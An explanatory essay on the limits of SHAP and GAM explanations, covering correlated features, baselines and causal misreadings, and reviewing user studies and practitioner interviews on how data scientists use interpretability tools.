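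### Correlated features

Many real features are correlated without being exact copies, and their SHAP values then depend on how the software fills in the features it treats as unknown. The conditional approach uses values typical of people who share the known features. The interventional approach draws values from the data at large and ignores the correlation. Suppose a model uses feature A, which adds 10 to a prediction, and ignores feature B, an exact copy of A. The conditional approach gives each feature 5, because knowing B reveals A, while the interventional approach gives A the full 10 and B zero.

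Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a catch-22. The conditional approach can expose a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race, but it requires a second statistical model of how the features relate, and that model can be wrong. The interventional approach credits only the features the model uses, but it runs the model on combinations that don't exist, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data contains no such people, but the model's outputs for them still affect the chart.

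A chart labeled "SHAP" may use either approach. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent, so in practice it computes something close to the interventional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, still lists the choice between the two as an open debate.

Correlation also makes rankings unstable when a team retrains its model. If two features are nearly interchangeable, which one the model relies on can depend on chance during training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a lending model in which income and debt-to-income ratio can each rank first in about half of 20 training runs on the same data. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

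Caraker and colleagues also proved that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every feature above or below every other. Equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same across models must be wrong about some of them. Reporting a tie avoids this conflict by giving up completeness. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models leaves interchangeable features tied, and in their tests it cut reversals to below 1%.

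Despite this result, a chart can describe one fixed model correctly, as when it puts income first for a deployed lending model that relies on income. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the chart that income matters more than debt for borrowers in general, or that next month's version of the model will work the same way.

### What the average bar leaves out

The global chart drops minus signs, so its bars don't show whether high values of a feature raise or lower predictions. A data scientist who expects more education to raise predicted income could see "education" near the top and be satisfied, even if the model had learned the reverse.

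Averages also hide large effects on small groups. Suppose a feature raises the log-odds by 1.9 for one person in 20 and lowers them by 0.1 for everyone else. Its average absolute effect is 0.19, so it ranks below a feature that moves every prediction by 0.2, even though it may decide the outcome for one person in 20.

Using a model trained on the Adult data, Okeson and colleagues showed that averages can hide how much a feature's influence varies between people. Capital gain had the third-longest bar, with an average of 0.73, but it was among the three most influential features for only 20% of people. Weekly hours had a shorter bar, at 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by range, the gap between its highest and lowest SHAP values, because a few people had extremely large losses. Those losses could be data errors or a real pattern, but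 someone using the standard ranking would have no reason to check.

### The comparison behind each bar

A SHAP value measures a difference from a baseline, which is normally the model's average output over a background dataset. For a weighted sum of independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value for that feature and the average. If each year of age adds 0.05 to the log-odds and the average age is 40, a 50-year-old gets +0.5 for age and a 40-year-old gets zero. If the data scientist changes the background data to a group of managers whose average age is 50, the 50-year-old gets zero instead, although neither the person nor the model has changed.

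A bar of zero can therefore mean that this person's age is average for the comparison group, so it doesn't show that the model ignores age. Kumar and colleagues describe Shapley values as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output. That may not be what anyone wants to know. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want a comparison with successful applicants. There may also be no real person whose prediction equals the average.

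A positive bar also doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0, and someone with x = 1 scores the maximum of 2, so x gets a contribution of +2. Yet raising or lowering x would reduce that person's score.

### Attribution read as cause

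The most tempting mistake is to treat a feature's influence on a prediction as its influence on the real outcome. Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg (a co-creator of SHAP) and colleagues demonstrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated 10,000 customers, so they knew the true causes, and trained a model to predict who would renew a subscription. The three longest bars in the SHAP chart were for discounts, advertising spending and the number of bugs a customer reported.

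In the single-feature plots, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal slightly less likely. But customers who needed the product used it more, encountered more bugs, reported more of them and renewed anyway. The model had no column for need, so bug reports acted as a proxy for it. Larger discounts had a small positive effect on renewal, but they appeared to reduce it because sales staff offered them to customers who seemed likely to leave.

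The pattern for advertising is more dangerous than the one for bugs because it looks sensible, while the idea that bugs please customers invites suspicion. In the simulation, advertising spending had no effect on renewal, but it was correlated with product use and recent upgrades, which did. The model used spending as a proxy for both, so a manager who read the chart as advice would have bought more advertising without increasing renewals.

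In each of these cases, the chart correctly showed a pattern that helped to predict renewals, which is enough for a revenue forecast. Dillon and colleagues recommend separate causal methods for deciding what to change. One such method, which adjusted for product use and upgrades, gave no evidence that advertising had an effect. The plot for the state of the economy did match the economy's true effect, because the economy was independent of the other features and of any unmeasured factors.

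A feature's sign can mislead even when there is no hidden cause. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a carbohydrate-rich breakfast lowers the predicted probability of diabetes, probably because it changes what another feature implies, much as a doctor would worry less about a high blood-sugar reading taken straight after a meal. That paper and *Causal SHAP* (2025) both propose versions of SHAP that account for causal relationships among the features. These methods can help only as far as those relationships are known or can be inferred from the data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that the conditions for a causal reading of Shapley values remain restrictive.

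### When explanations disagree

A practitioner who distrusts one explanation may try another method, but the two explanations often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. They ran the methods on four datasets, two of tabular data, one of news text and one of images. For each pair of methods they measured, among other things, how many top features the two shared and whether those features had the same rank and sign.

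One tabular dataset, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants in Florida and is a standard test case for racial bias. Although it had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in broadly opposite orders for some defendants when applied to a neural network trained on it. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. On news text, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images when both worked with large patches of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

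Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, data scientists and researchers either described an arbitrary way of resolving such conflicts, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to resolve them. When respondents saw a disagreement between Kernel SHAP and another method, they chose Kernel SHAP about two-thirds of the time.

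Two explanations can disagree and both be faithful, because the methods measure different things. In the age example, a gradient method gives a 40-year-old a value of 0.05, the effect of one more year, while SHAP gives zero, because 40 is the average age. Both values are correct, but a data scientist who reads each as "the importance of age" will see a contradiction and have no sound way to resolve it.

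Agreement between explanation methods also does not prove that they are faithful to the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This makes the charts easier to use, but two methods that agree can still share the same error. Faithfulness is also hard to measure directly because the true importance of each feature in a black-box model is usually unknown. Researchers have proposed many substitute measures, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that having so many leaves users unsure how to proceed. Kumar and colleagues also cite research showing that the builder of a discriminatory model can make its explanations look harmless.

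### What a glassbox model fixes

Practitioners can avoid the need for a separate explanation by using a GAM, whose curves are the model itself and so describe it exactly. The curves can still misrepresent the data, however. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained GAMs with several algorithms on ten datasets. On COMPAS, one GAM showed almost no effect of race and another showed a strong one, though their ranking accuracy was nearly the same (0.745 and 0.743, where 1 is perfect).

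The GAM with the flat curve for race came from an algorithm that favours a few strong features. Such a model can learn a racial pattern from correlated features, so a flat curve does not show that the data or the predictions are free of bias. On the Adult data, the same algorithm's prediction error was 5% higher than the standard Explainable Boosting Machine's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other".

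The choice of algorithm also affects which data faults a reader can see. In hospital data that Chang and colleagues examined, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this test for healthier patients, so the predicted risk of death should drop sharply at 332. The Explainable Boosting Machine showed the drop, but a GAM made of smooth curves blurred it. However, jagged models also produced jumps in simulated data where the true pattern was smooth, so a jump is a reason to check the data, not proof of a fault.

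A GAM therefore removes the errors that come from the explanation method, but few of those that come from the reader:

| Error | Where it comes from | Does a GAM avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error or impossible inputs distort the values | Method | Yes |
| Equal division hides whether features overlap or work together | Method | Partly: it has no hidden interactions, but correlated features can still share an effect arbitrarily |
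| An average hides direction and small groups | Chart design, and a reader who looks no further | The curves show direction, but an importance ranking has the same fault |
| A contribution is read in the wrong units or without its baseline | Reader | No |
| One model's pattern is taken as a fact about the data | Reader | No |
| Influence on a prediction is taken as a cause | Reader | No |

When researchers tested data scientists on SHAP and GAM charts, many misread them. Software that represented the models more faithfully would not prevent these mistakes.

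Enouen and Liu suggest that practitioners who keep a black box train a GAM on the same data and compare the two models' accuracy. If the GAM does as well, the black box probably gains little from interactions between features, which SHAP obscures, and its SHAP values are generally safe to use. If the GAM does worse, practitioners should be wary of the SHAP values. Chang and colleagues report scores that allow a rough version of this check. On the Adult data, the best GAM and the best black box both scored 0.930, so the black box passes. On the hospital data, the best GAM scored 0.835 and a black box scored 0.860, so that black box's SHAP values call for caution.

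Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. A model that uses feature A and ignores its copy, B, is exactly a GAM, yet conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between A and B. Enouen and Liu's theorems allow for this, because when features are correlated, SHAP loses information about some models that a GAM can represent exactly. Two equally accurate models can also work differently, so training the GAM to reproduce the black box's predictions is a stricter test. If a GAM is as accurate as the black box, the data scientist can deploy the GAM instead and read its curves directly.

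## What happens when data scientists look for faults with these tools

Harmanpreet Kaur led the two main studies of whether interpretability tools help data scientists judge a model. In the 2020 study, data scientists with GAM or SHAP charts missed most of the faults in a dataset, yet felt fairly sure that they understood the charts. Every participant had a tool, so the study cannot show whether the charts helped or harmed their work. The 2024 study added a group without ready-made charts, and that group answered more questions correctly.

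### Eleven data scientists and six issues

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their daily work, then built a test around six common issues from the interviews. They altered the Adult income data, trained models on it, and gave 11 data scientists a notebook, a document for running code and viewing the results. Six people used a GAM and its charts, and five used SHAP charts of a black-box model of similar accuracy. Everyone had a printed tutorial and could explore freely before answering ten questions, six of which were about the issues from the interviews.

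One of the issues was missing data. Analysts often fill in a missing value with the average, so Kaur and colleagues changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000. Because they changed only high earners' ages, the model learned that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to have a high income, and its predictions spiked at 38. A careful reader would ask why people of 38 differ so much from those of 37 or 39, then look at the data.

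| Issue | How participants met it | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled with the average | A false age of 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal workers listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
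| Change over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence for debugging | A request to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six issues on average, but this average overstates how useful the charts were. Anyone who knows that jobs and wages have changed since 1994 can doubt an old model without looking at a chart, and most people could see that 20 errors were too few to learn from. The other four issues were faults in the data. Participants noticed these 11 times out of a possible 44 (11 people times four faults), or 25%.

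The test was also easier than ordinary work, where nobody points to the column with the fault. Kaur and colleagues asked about each affected feature by name and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on misleading signals that they had planted in the data. Three types of post-hoc explanation were ineffective at exposing a signal that the user did not already know about, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to a planted signal in models that did not use it. In those tests the explanations were at fault, whereas Kaur and colleagues' participants could see the spike at 38 and seven of the 11 did not question it.

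Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. These ratings cannot be compared directly with the share of faults they found, but they were high for people who had missed so many faults. Confidence fell below 5 on the question about the 20 errors, where most people recognized the problem. On Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire, average trust in the tool was 3.7 before the task and 3.9 after, a negligible change for such a small group.

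The participants' comments show how people can overlook a visible fault. One GAM user remarked that an age of 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, was not sure why, but concluded that it "makes sense". A SHAP user compared averages in the data, found that they matched the chart, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the averages and the chart both reflected the same false ages, so the match was no reason for confidence. Several people trusted the tools because they were public and popular. By contrast, two made little use of them, one after failing to understand how SHAP calculates its scores.

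In *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) partly repeated Kaur's study with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING, using less familiar credit data instead of the income data. Baghele planted the same kind of spike by giving 10% of the good borrowers the average value of one feature, and nine of the ten participants noticed it. The ten did no better than Kaur's participants at finding duplicate categories, redundant features and arbitrary categories. They found four in 30 chances, while Kaur's participants found seven in 33.

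Participants who noticed the spike did not always act on it. One called the jump interesting and then gave the top rating for confidence in the explanation. Baghele found this failure to follow up a suspicion more often than blind acceptance. Yet the bank's data scientists were reluctant to deploy the model. They rated their willingness at 2.85 out of 7, partly because the model's accuracy was low and partly because they did not fully understand the explanations. Some also wanted to ask business colleagues whether the patterns made sense. The two studies differed in workplace, dataset and model, so it is unclear why so many more people noticed the spike at the bank.

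### What 197 data scientists understood

Kaur and colleagues followed their observations with a survey of 197 people who had some experience of machine learning. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but participants saw finished output instead of exploring for themselves. Each participant saw output from either GAM or SHAP. About half saw the real charts. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared to be the most important. The four resulting groups had 46 to 51 people each.

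They asked everyone to describe what the axes meant. One axis in each chart showed a score, labelled "Score" for GAMs and "SHAP value" for SHAP.

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature | Chart of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
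| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The marking was strict. Someone who wrote only "SHAP value" may have known more, and a person can identify the most important feature without being able to define the units. But about half the participants failed even by a lenient standard. Many of them mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group, and anyone who does this will misjudge what a long bar means.

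Scrambling the charts made participants less confident that the model was reasonable, whichever tool they used. This suggests that data scientists respond to more than the presence of a chart. With scrambled charts, GAM users were also more sceptical of the model than SHAP users were. Nobody had told participants about the scrambling, so those who believed the charts had good reason to doubt a model that seemed to rely on odd features.

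Their confidence in the model fell, but their willingness to deploy it did not. Kaur and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in deployment ratings, in confidence that the explanations were reasonable, or in how often people voiced suspicions. With about 50 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated deployment favourably, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave a low rating.

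Many people justified a favourable rating by citing their experience with similar accuracy figures, or with a story that made the chart seem sensible. One participant with scrambled SHAP charts wrote that a college education, full-time private-sector work, marriage and being white pointed to a high income, which "makes actual sense". Another, with normal charts, reasoned that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets. Inheritance could make someone richer, but it explains earnings poorly. The sceptics tended to ask for more tests or to question a specific pattern, such as the spike in the late thirties. A few favourable ratings may have been sounder than they look. For example, one participant wanted to deploy the model to find out whether it worked.

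Some of the survey's results favour the tools. GAM users answered more of the four chart-reading questions correctly than SHAP users, felt more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort. Participants who were more confident in their understanding also tended to read the charts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. Part of that correlation may come from the difference between the tools, since GAM users scored higher on both measures. Still, it shows that participants had some sense of whether they could read a chart, although reading a chart correctly is only part of judging a model.

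The study had no group without tools, which limits what it can show. Data scientists with only the raw data might have noticed data faults even less often than the study's 25% of chances. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes designs that address this problem. In one, some participants see a faulty model's predictions with explanations and others see only the predictions. In another, participants choose between two models that perform about equally well in testing, one of which contains a bug.

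### A comparison with people who had no ready-made charts

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, divided 119 practitioners into five groups. One group had GAM charts and another had SHAP charts. A third used a GAM with Microsoft's interactive Explanation Dashboard, and a fourth used SHAP with Google's interactive What-If Tool. The comparison group had an ordinary notebook and a black-box model, with no interpretability tool. All five groups worked on the Adult data with the false ages of 38 and the two education columns.

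The comparison group had some tools for explaining the model but had to produce its own evidence, while the other group received ready-made charts. The comparison group's notebook contained code for ranking the features and calculating each feature's effect, but the effects came out as raw numbers that participants would have to plot themselves. The notebook also linked to software for explaining single predictions, but did not include the code to run it.

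Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions: which feature to remove from the model, which age range was most likely to have a high income, what the model had predicted for one person, why it had misclassified another, and which change would reverse a prediction. Each question had an optional hint.

| | No ready-made charts | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
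| Participants | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Minutes spent on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints opened (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Kaur and colleagues report "17%" lower accuracy among tool users, meaning 17 percentage points. The comparison group scored 59.2%, or about three of the five questions, while the tool users averaged 42.3%, or about two. In relative terms, the tool users gave about 29% fewer correct answers. The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 24 points.

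The tool users' scores were close to what guessing would produce. Every question had five options, two of them correct, so random guessing would average 40%, and all four tool groups scored within five points of that. The comparison group did clearly better than chance but still got two in five questions wrong.

The difference in time is large but harder to interpret. The comparison group averaged nearly 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 17, so some people must have taken far longer than others. They also spent some of that time finding methods and writing code, which people with ready-made charts didn't have to do.

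Kaur and colleagues found that dashboard users were as quick and as inaccurate as a comparison group with static charts, and reported as much mental effort. They had predicted that dashboard users would take longer and answer more accurately, because they expected the dashboards to encourage careful exploration. One dashboard user described the What-If Tool as "extremely burdensome to navigate", and another complained that the Explanation Dashboard required too many clicks for one small change.

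### Why ready-made charts might lower accuracy

Kaur and colleagues propose an explanation based on bounded rationality, an idea associated with the economist Herbert Simon. People have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they cannot weigh every option. Instead they satisfice, meaning they stop at the first option that seems good enough. Someone ordering food may pick a popular dish without reading the whole menu, and will usually eat well. The shortcut does harm when options that seem good enough are often wrong.

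Kaur and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. It predicts that a certain 37-year-old survived, and a data scientist wants to know what would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare from $52.55 to $10 does. Raising this first-class passenger's age to 70 does not, even though older passengers were less likely to survive. Someone who accepts the first plausible answer will choose age, and will find the mistake only by running the model again.

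On this explanation, a ready-made chart replaces the work that would have exposed such mistakes. The comparison group had to decide what evidence they needed and how to get it. They read documentation and wrote code far more often than the tool users, and they were less confident in their answers. People with static charts opened half as many hints and reported less effort. Some said the charts matched common sense, which gave them little reason to look further.

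The account is less convincing for the dashboards. Kaur and colleagues attribute poor results with static charts to how easy the charts were, and with dashboards to how hard the dashboards were. Both explanations may be true, but a theory that allows for both can fit almost any outcome. The researchers suggest that moderate effort works best. Testing this would require deliberately varying the effort and predicting the results in advance.

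*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a theoretical paper, also assumes that people have bounded rationality, but it describes how explanations could help them. If a person finds it hard to work out the answer from the raw data, an explanation may make it easier to judge whether the model's prediction is correct. Whether a chart helps would then depend on whether it makes checking easier or leads people to skip it.

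The answers only partly support the satisficing explanation. Kaur and colleagues gave each question two right options and three wrong ones. One right option was the accurate answer, and the other was easy to reach through a common belief about income. One wrong option matched a quick glance at the chart, another matched a common belief, and the last had no special appeal. The table below combines the four tool groups, using the paper's counts and accuracy scores.

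| Answer chosen | Expected from random choice | No ready-made charts | Any of the four tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Plausible and right | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| Plausible but wrong | 40% | 35% | 43% |
| Wrong with no special appeal | 20% | 6% | 15% |

Kaur and colleagues treat a preference for plausible answers as a sign of satisficing. The tool users chose plausible answers 60% of the time, but three of the five options were plausible, so choosing at random would give the same rate. The comparison group chose them 39% of the time. The evidence that tool users did less work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were drawn to plausible answers.

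The design of the questions may have inflated the difference between the groups, but it cannot account for most of it. One wrong option was designed to look right at a glance, and the comparison group often had no chart in view. For the question about a single prediction, for example, tool users saw the chart beside the question, while the comparison group saw it only if they opened the hint. In the same counts, however, only about seven points of the 17-point gap came from plausible wrong answers, and more than nine came from wrong answers with no special appeal.

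Hints alone do not explain the comparison group's advantage. Its members opened twice as many hints as people with static charts, but dashboard users opened slightly more than the comparison group and scored no better than the other tool users.

Unfamiliarity with the tools is harder to rule out as an explanation. Tool users had to learn what the charts meant within a short session, while the comparison group could use ordinary coding. People who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were less likely to choose the wrong answer that seemed right from a glance at the chart. But the relationship was weak, and experience did not predict satisficing overall. Using the tools for weeks could still make a difference that survey answers about hours of past experience don't show.

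Low stakes could also have contributed. Participants received a $25 gift card for finishing, whatever their score. Every group was paid the same way, so the payment can't explain the gap by itself, but it may have interacted with the charts. Someone with little reason to try hard can answer in four minutes if a chart is already on the screen, while a data scientist whose name will be on the deployed model might use the same chart to check more. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding good performance might change the results, though they think the rewards would have to be large to matter to professionals.

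Some participants may also have made no effort, or may not have been practitioners. Kaur and colleagues recruited through channels such as Reddit, Twitter and Discord, and accepted people's own ratings of their experience. They removed seven responses that looked like spam. Kaur met this problem in a later study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which first recruited on Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. Interviews showed that most of these participants knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited through universities, professional groups and trusted contacts instead.

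The 2024 participants probably relied less on generative AI, since their questionnaire dates from 2022. But careless or unqualified participants would help explain scores close to chance. They would not create a gap between groups if they were equally common in each, but they could if more of them abandoned the harder task in the comparison group. Kaur and colleagues worried that people would drop out of that group and added hints to prevent it. The five groups ended up similar in size, which is some evidence against uneven dropout but does not rule it out.

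Even if none of these alternatives explains the gap, the experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing a chart, because the comparison group differed from the others in several ways. It had no ready-made charts, had reasons to write code, and read more documentation. A better test would give some participants the charts and also require them to check each answer with code. If they did at least as well as the comparison group, the harm would come from skipping the check, and teams could keep using the charts.

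### How far the 2024 result reaches

The result comes from one altered dataset from 1994 and five questions, with about 24 people in each group. Each question is worth 20 percentage points of a person's score, so one badly worded question could change the results substantially. The scores measure how well people understood the data and model, not whether they found the planted faults or made a good decision about deployment. However, participants separately rated how likely the data were to contain missing-value errors and redundant features, and those with more correct answers tended to suspect more errors (correlation 0.30).

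Participants using SHAP did much better in a 2026 study by Naqvi and colleagues. In sessions that averaged 68 minutes, 23 data scientists explored the *Titanic* data, thought aloud while a researcher watched, and answered ten multiple-choice questions. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, so people with ready-made charts do not always score close to chance. However, the questions, data and recruitment were different, and the researcher's presence may also have discouraged careless answers. Everyone had SHAP, so the study cannot show whether it raised or lowered their scores.

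In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation module in DashAI, a program for building models without programming. Ten novices and ten experts used three explanation methods, including SHAP. Between 80% and 100% of participants completed each task, and they generally rated the explanations as useful and accurate. The researchers conclude that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that the system was predictable. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, so it gives little support for a claim of improvement. The researchers also planted no faults, so high trust could have been deserved or misplaced.

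No later study appears to have repeated the 2024 comparison of practitioners with and without ready-made charts, so only one experiment supports the claim that such charts reduce data scientists' understanding. Both the 2020 study and Baghele's partial repetition support the weaker claim that data scientists with charts often miss faults in the data, although the bank's data scientists did notice a prominent spike.

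### Experience, confidence and willingness to deploy

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. People who read the charts more accurately also tended to give lower ratings. But each extra point of confidence that the explanations were reasonable was associated with a deployment rating about 0.37 points higher, after adjusting for other factors. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results are better treated as hypotheses that still need testing.

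More experienced participants were also slightly less confident in the explanations (a correlation of −0.17) and the model (−0.27). Kaur and colleagues call these relationships strong, but experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in confidence in the explanations and 7% for the model. Individuals varied widely. A participant with two months of experience worried that the age spike described a very specific group who would soon grow older, while one with four years saw no problems in scrambled GAM charts.

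In the 2024 experiment, less encouragingly, experience with machine learning did not stop people from satisficing. More accurate participants were also less confident in their answers (correlation −0.25), which seems to contradict the 2020 survey, where better chart readers were more confident in their understanding. Both results can be true, because the survey questions were about reading charts and the experiment's were about the data and the model. The experiment's correlation also covers all five groups, and the comparison group was both more accurate and less confident than the rest. That difference alone could produce a negative correlation overall, even if confidence rose with accuracy within each group.

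Expertise did not clearly improve accuracy in the 2026 study either. Novices scored about seven points higher than experts, but the gap could easily be due to chance because there were only 11 novices and 12 experts. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues found a clearer difference in how the two groups worked. Novices studied the SHAP charts closely, returned to them before answering, and mostly treated them as the truth. Experts began with a question about the data, skimmed the charts, and checked them against their own knowledge, sometimes by writing code.

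The experts' caution was sometimes misplaced. Several blamed SHAP for problems in the data or the model, and took the odd patterns as a reason to ignore the tool. Only two experts recognized that SHAP had not caused these problems and that its charts had helped reveal them. In the DashAI study, too, experts were more reserved than novices and more critical of how complete the explanations were.

Lower trust among experienced practitioners can mean that they recognize faulty models or that they are wary of every model. The 2020 survey cannot show which, because participants rated only models trained on the data with the false ages.

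## How practitioners use interpretability tools at work

At work, practitioners decide for themselves when to use an interpretability tool, whereas in an experiment researchers give data scientists a dataset, a chart and a list of questions. Practitioners also often have to convince other people that a model is ready. In interviews and surveys, they describe using explanations both to find faults in models and to win approval for them. These studies are good evidence of what people say they do and why, but they cannot show whether anyone's trust was accurate, because that would require independently checking the models people trusted and the ones they rejected.

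Two early interview studies examined how organisations use explanations. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, mostly data scientists and machine-learning engineers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Hong and colleagues recruited people with experience of interpretability problems, starting with their own contacts, so their sample probably leans towards people who already cared about the subject.

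### Choosing features and finding faults

Interpretability work can start before a model exists. Hong and colleagues' interviewees in finance asked business analysts early on which variables should matter in predicting, for example, credit risk. In heavily regulated industries, some data scientists and auditors together wrote a "model white paper" explaining what each feature meant and why using it would be legal.

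Once they had a model, interviewees tried it on cases where they knew how it should behave, searched for unusual cases it might get wrong, and ranked the features to see whether the influential ones were plausible. One consultant found the top-ranked features usually too obvious to be informative, and looked for anything new around the fifth and sixth. Many interviewees had experimented with LIME and SHAP on single predictions but were often uneasy about these tools. A data scientist in banking got very different results each time they ran LIME. They found SHAP consistent but would not call that good enough.

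Engineers looking for faults were also the most common users of explanations in Bhatt and colleagues' study, ahead of domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. One of the data scientists who had no tools yet wondered whether 5 features might work as well as 60, and how to divide credit between features that affect each other. SHAP is poorly suited to answering this, because two features can have equal SHAP values whether they overlap or work together.

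The review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that since 2023 practitioners have made interpretability toolkits part of their daily work and increasingly tailor SHAP and LIME output to the people who will see it. Uptake still depends on the field. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in language-processing software, ten from industry and five from universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. All 15 used SHAP, LIME or both, but only four considered their methods sufficient for their purposes. The specialists had trouble judging whether an explanation was good and sometimes lacked the background to interpret it, for example when an engineer has to understand an explanation about a medical text.

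Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and the *Los Angeles Times*, for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (September 2026). Nobody explicitly said that their organisation used explanation algorithms, although one person thought that the engineers on their team "probably use everything". The debugging that interviewees described was mostly manual, such as picking a few readers and checking what the system recommended to them. Many were more concerned with old infrastructure, scattered data and small teams.

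### Persuading clients, managers and auditors

Many of Hong and colleagues' interviewees said that persuading others to trust a model often took priority in their interpretability work. The 15 language specialists had similar priorities. Dhaini and colleagues classed justifying a model's outputs as a motive for 13 of them, and controlling or improving the model as a motive for only six. A data scientist at a consultancy wanted explanations to "reassure the clients" and remove obstacles to adopting AI.

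Charts made for data scientists do not always persuade other people. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, mainly at European institutions, between April and November 2025. One developer had shown SHAP plots to business colleagues, who were used to regression coefficients and could not follow them. The developer then translated each plot by hand into a plain description of whether a feature's effect was linear, inverse or more complex.

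Another interviewee described using language models to make Shapley values easier to understand. This can make the explanation less faithful, because the language model may leave out or change what SHAP calculated. An executive at an AI vendor warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the actual input, and stressed constant manual checking.

Newsrooms use dashboards for a similar purpose. One person interviewed by Kareem and colleagues used them to show coworkers how the recommender's behaviour compared with what they had asked for, and found the evidence "very compelling". Another used data on an article's features to explain to editors why it had not attracted the young readers they expected.

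Financial organisations also use explanations to satisfy regulators. Regulation required those in Bhatt and colleagues' study to audit every deployed model internally, and their data scientists saw explanations as a way to test whether a model was sound. A specialist who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that a system without explanations would not get approval. Two project managers at a bank said that, as they understood the rules, European regulators do not allow black-box models in decision-making. The pressure varies by region, and an executive at a vendor in Asia said that regulators there rarely asked how a model worked.

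Requiring explanations does not ensure that anyone studies them. One research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, but that it sometimes became a "checkbox". A few of Hong and colleagues' interviewees implied that merely including an explanation could comfort people, because it signalled that the team had been diligent.

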